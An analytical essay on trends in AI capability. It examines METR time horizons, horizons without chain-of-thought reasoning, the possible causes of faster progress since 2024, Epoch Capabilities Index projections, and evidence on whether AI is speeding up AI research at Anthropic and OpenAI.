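Measuring progress by how long tasks take humans may also exaggerate the change around 2024. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared how long each task takes humans with how hard AI systems found it. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's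 horizon was about four minutes in 2023, and o1's was about 40 minutes at the end of 2024, so the best models passed through this easier range just when the trend seemed to speed up.

Growth remained fast after that stretch. In METR's revised estimates, the time horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. That is 2.4 doublings in 273 days, or one every 113 days, which is slower than the 89-day rate but still much faster than one every seven months. The 113-day rate is imprecise because it is based on only two models, and both estimates have wide margins of error.

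By 2026, the best models were solving so many of METR's tasks that it could no longer measure their limits well. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from five to 66 hours. Lee (2026) pointed to this uncertainty in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* and concluded that the apparent acceleration of the previous few months might be a statistical artifact. In May, METR added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

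The long-run trend is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would affect the trend, and the recalculation couldn't rule this out.

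METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Some of these abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

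### Progress without written reasoning

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al.) measures how much models can do when they have to answer immediately, without first writing out their reasoning, which is called a chain of thought (CoT). The researchers, from Redwood Research and several partner organisations, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks.

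The horizon without written reasoning doubled every 373 days and reached about three minutes with GPT-5.5. That rate gives roughly eightfold growth between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, while METR's figure since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, would give 400-fold growth. Ward and colleagues conclude that most gains since GPT-4 came from written reasoning, not from more reasoning within a single step of the network.

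The contrast is less certain than it appears, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes METR's long-run figure of 196. As a check, the researchers replaced human time with the number of tokens that o3-mini, a reasoning model, needed to solve each problem. On that scale, the horizon doubled every 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571. The two studies also used different tasks, with Redwood's benchmarks ranging from factual questions to tool use and METR's tasks mostly concerning software.

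A reasoning model may also perform below its ability when forced to answer immediately, because developers trained it to write out its reasoning first. Even so, GPT-5.5's horizon without written reasoning was only about three minutes after extensive reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning had mainly improved what a model can work out in one step, we would expect a much longer horizon.

### Separating the possible causes

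Reinforcement learning fits the timing well, and it trains the kinds of skills that improved most. But companies also began letting models reason for longer at about the same time. The effects of these two changes are hard to separate because reinforcement learning teaches a model to use the extra reasoning, as it did with R1-Zero. A study that only compares short answers with long ones will attribute all of the gain from longer reasoning to inference compute, even though training made the long answers useful.

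Larger training budgets explain less of the change. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that reasoning models had improved largely without larger training runs. The best score on FrontierMath, for example, had risen from about 10 to 25 percent since the start of the year. Training compute was also growing quickly before 2024, so its steady growth can't explain a change in the rate of progress. Spending on inference is a more likely explanation, since companies pay for longer reasoning each time a model answers.

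Developers also concentrated on skills that a computer can check, so the measures may have risen faster than general ability. The three measures that sped up lean heavily towards mathematics and programming, as Epoch AI acknowledges. WeirdML, which also involves programming but under unusual conditions, showed no speed-up. The weak results on METR's judgement tasks fit the same explanation. Models may have improved more slowly on tasks that developers couldn't score automatically, but hardly anyone has measured performance on such tasks over enough years to find out.

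These explanations can all be partly right. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems would produce longer reasoning and higher inference costs, and its largest gains would be on the problems that benchmarks contain. The evidence for a real speed-up on such tasks is much stronger than the evidence for an equal speed-up on other tasks.

### A one-time gain or a lasting one

Epoch AI's 2025 forecast and Ord's argument both imply that the faster rate is temporary, because the rapid growth of reinforcement learning compute probably ended around the start of 2026. Progress should then slow, though models would keep the capabilities they had gained.

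The gain would still be large. If time horizons doubled every 89 days for two years and then went back to doubling every 196 days, they would double 8.2 times in those two years instead of 3.7. Models would end up 4.5 doublings, or about 2.4 years, ahead of the old trend and would stay that far ahead.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl are more optimistic about further progress. If developers made such gains in this period without much larger training runs, there are probably more clever techniques left to find. On this view, new methods will provide the growth that reinforcement learning compute no longer can.

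The ECI gives a rough test. If growth in reinforcement learning compute had been driving progress and then slowed around the start of 2026, scores should have risen more slowly afterwards. The table uses record scores from Epoch AI's data.

| Period | Record at start and end | Gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to August 2025 | o1-mini to GPT-5 | 13.4 | 14.8 |
| August to December 2025 | GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.1 | 14.7 |
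| December 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5 | 7.4 | 15.0 |
| June to mid-August 2026 | No new record | 0 | 0 |

Progress didn't slow in the first half of 2026. The two months without a record are weak evidence of a later slowdown, because the best score also rose by only 0.3 points between August and mid-November 2025, before Gemini 3 Pro raised it by almost three. In mid-August, Claude Fable 5's score was still inside Epoch AI's 90 percent prediction interval.

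These results are evidence against a quick return to the old rate, but they don't show that the new rate will last. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, so its rapid growth may have ended later than outsiders thought. Better algorithms or larger pretrained models may also have kept progress fast for a while after that growth ended. In chess, Stockfish improved faster for about five years while its developers adopted neural networks, then returned to roughly its old rate. Less than two years of data on reasoning models can't rule out a similar pattern.

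Anthropic's own results suggest a second speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data that included unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of that earlier period was already in the reasoning era.

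Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

One company's scores can rise faster for a while as it overtakes its rivals, even if the best score across all companies rises no faster than before. In Epoch AI's public data, Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5, while Fable 5 held the record, so catching up may also explain Anthropic's speedup.

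Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on which models are counted. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged rate. Internal models make that harder to believe because they continue the steeper rise. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

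Scores at the start of 2027 should help distinguish between these possibilities. The next table projects scores at different rates, starting from the trend value of 162.0 in June 2026.

| Rate after June 2026 | ECI on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Return to the old rate, 6.4 points a year | 165.6 |
| Same rate as other reasoning models, 14.2 points a year | 170.0 |
| Twice that rate, 28.4 points a year | 178.0 |

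Epoch AI's 90 percent prediction interval for that date runs from 166.2 to 176.4. A record below 166.2 would favour the view that the speed-up is temporary, and one above 176.4 would be good evidence that the second speed-up extends beyond Anthropic.

### Whether AI now speeds up AI research

METR thinks the main cause of Anthropic's speed-up is that its researchers use AI. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 people there and examined data on training, hiring and AI use. They were confident that training compute hadn't started growing faster, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They thought new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but that none of these could explain why it had continued, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* "RSI" stands for recursive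 self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. If we apply that share to the extra 0.9 in the growth rate, AI adds about 0.7 and everything else adds 0.2. Without AI's help, Anthropic would then be improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

Outsiders can't properly check this reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of that evidence can be interpreted in several ways. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it's hard to tell exactly how much.

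Staff estimates were far higher than METR's. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said they worked about 12 times as fast with AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster. The work then takes

1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16

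of the original time, so the researcher is 1.8 times as productive. Even if coding took no time at all, the gain would be only twofold unless the other half also became faster. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that a large increase in code need not mean an equal increase in research progress. In the discussion of his post, a reader added that a team that can test more ideas may still find good ones about as often as before.

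OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On four- to eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. This is consistent with fast progress, but it doesn't show whether the doubling time was close to six months or three.

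AI's time horizon was much shorter in OpenAI's internal use than on METR's tests. OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of two- to four-hour tasks in October, whereas METR had put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in February. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, that the well-known charts overstate what AI can do in real work. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than those charts would predict. Four months is a short period for judging growth, but the shorter horizon inside OpenAI is what we would expect if benchmarks favour tasks with clear instructions and checkable results.

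The agents' success also depended on the type of task. They succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running models. OpenAI says that people remain central to its research, but the median researcher there said they would give up 30 percent of their team's compute to keep the agents for three months.

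AI can keep speeding up its own development only if each improvement in the models helps researchers by more than the next improvement becomes harder to find. AlphaZero also learned from trials that took little compute and could be scored exactly, which research lacks. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would impose major limits over the following 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR's researchers changed their understanding of these limits several times during the assessment and had little confidence in that conclusion.
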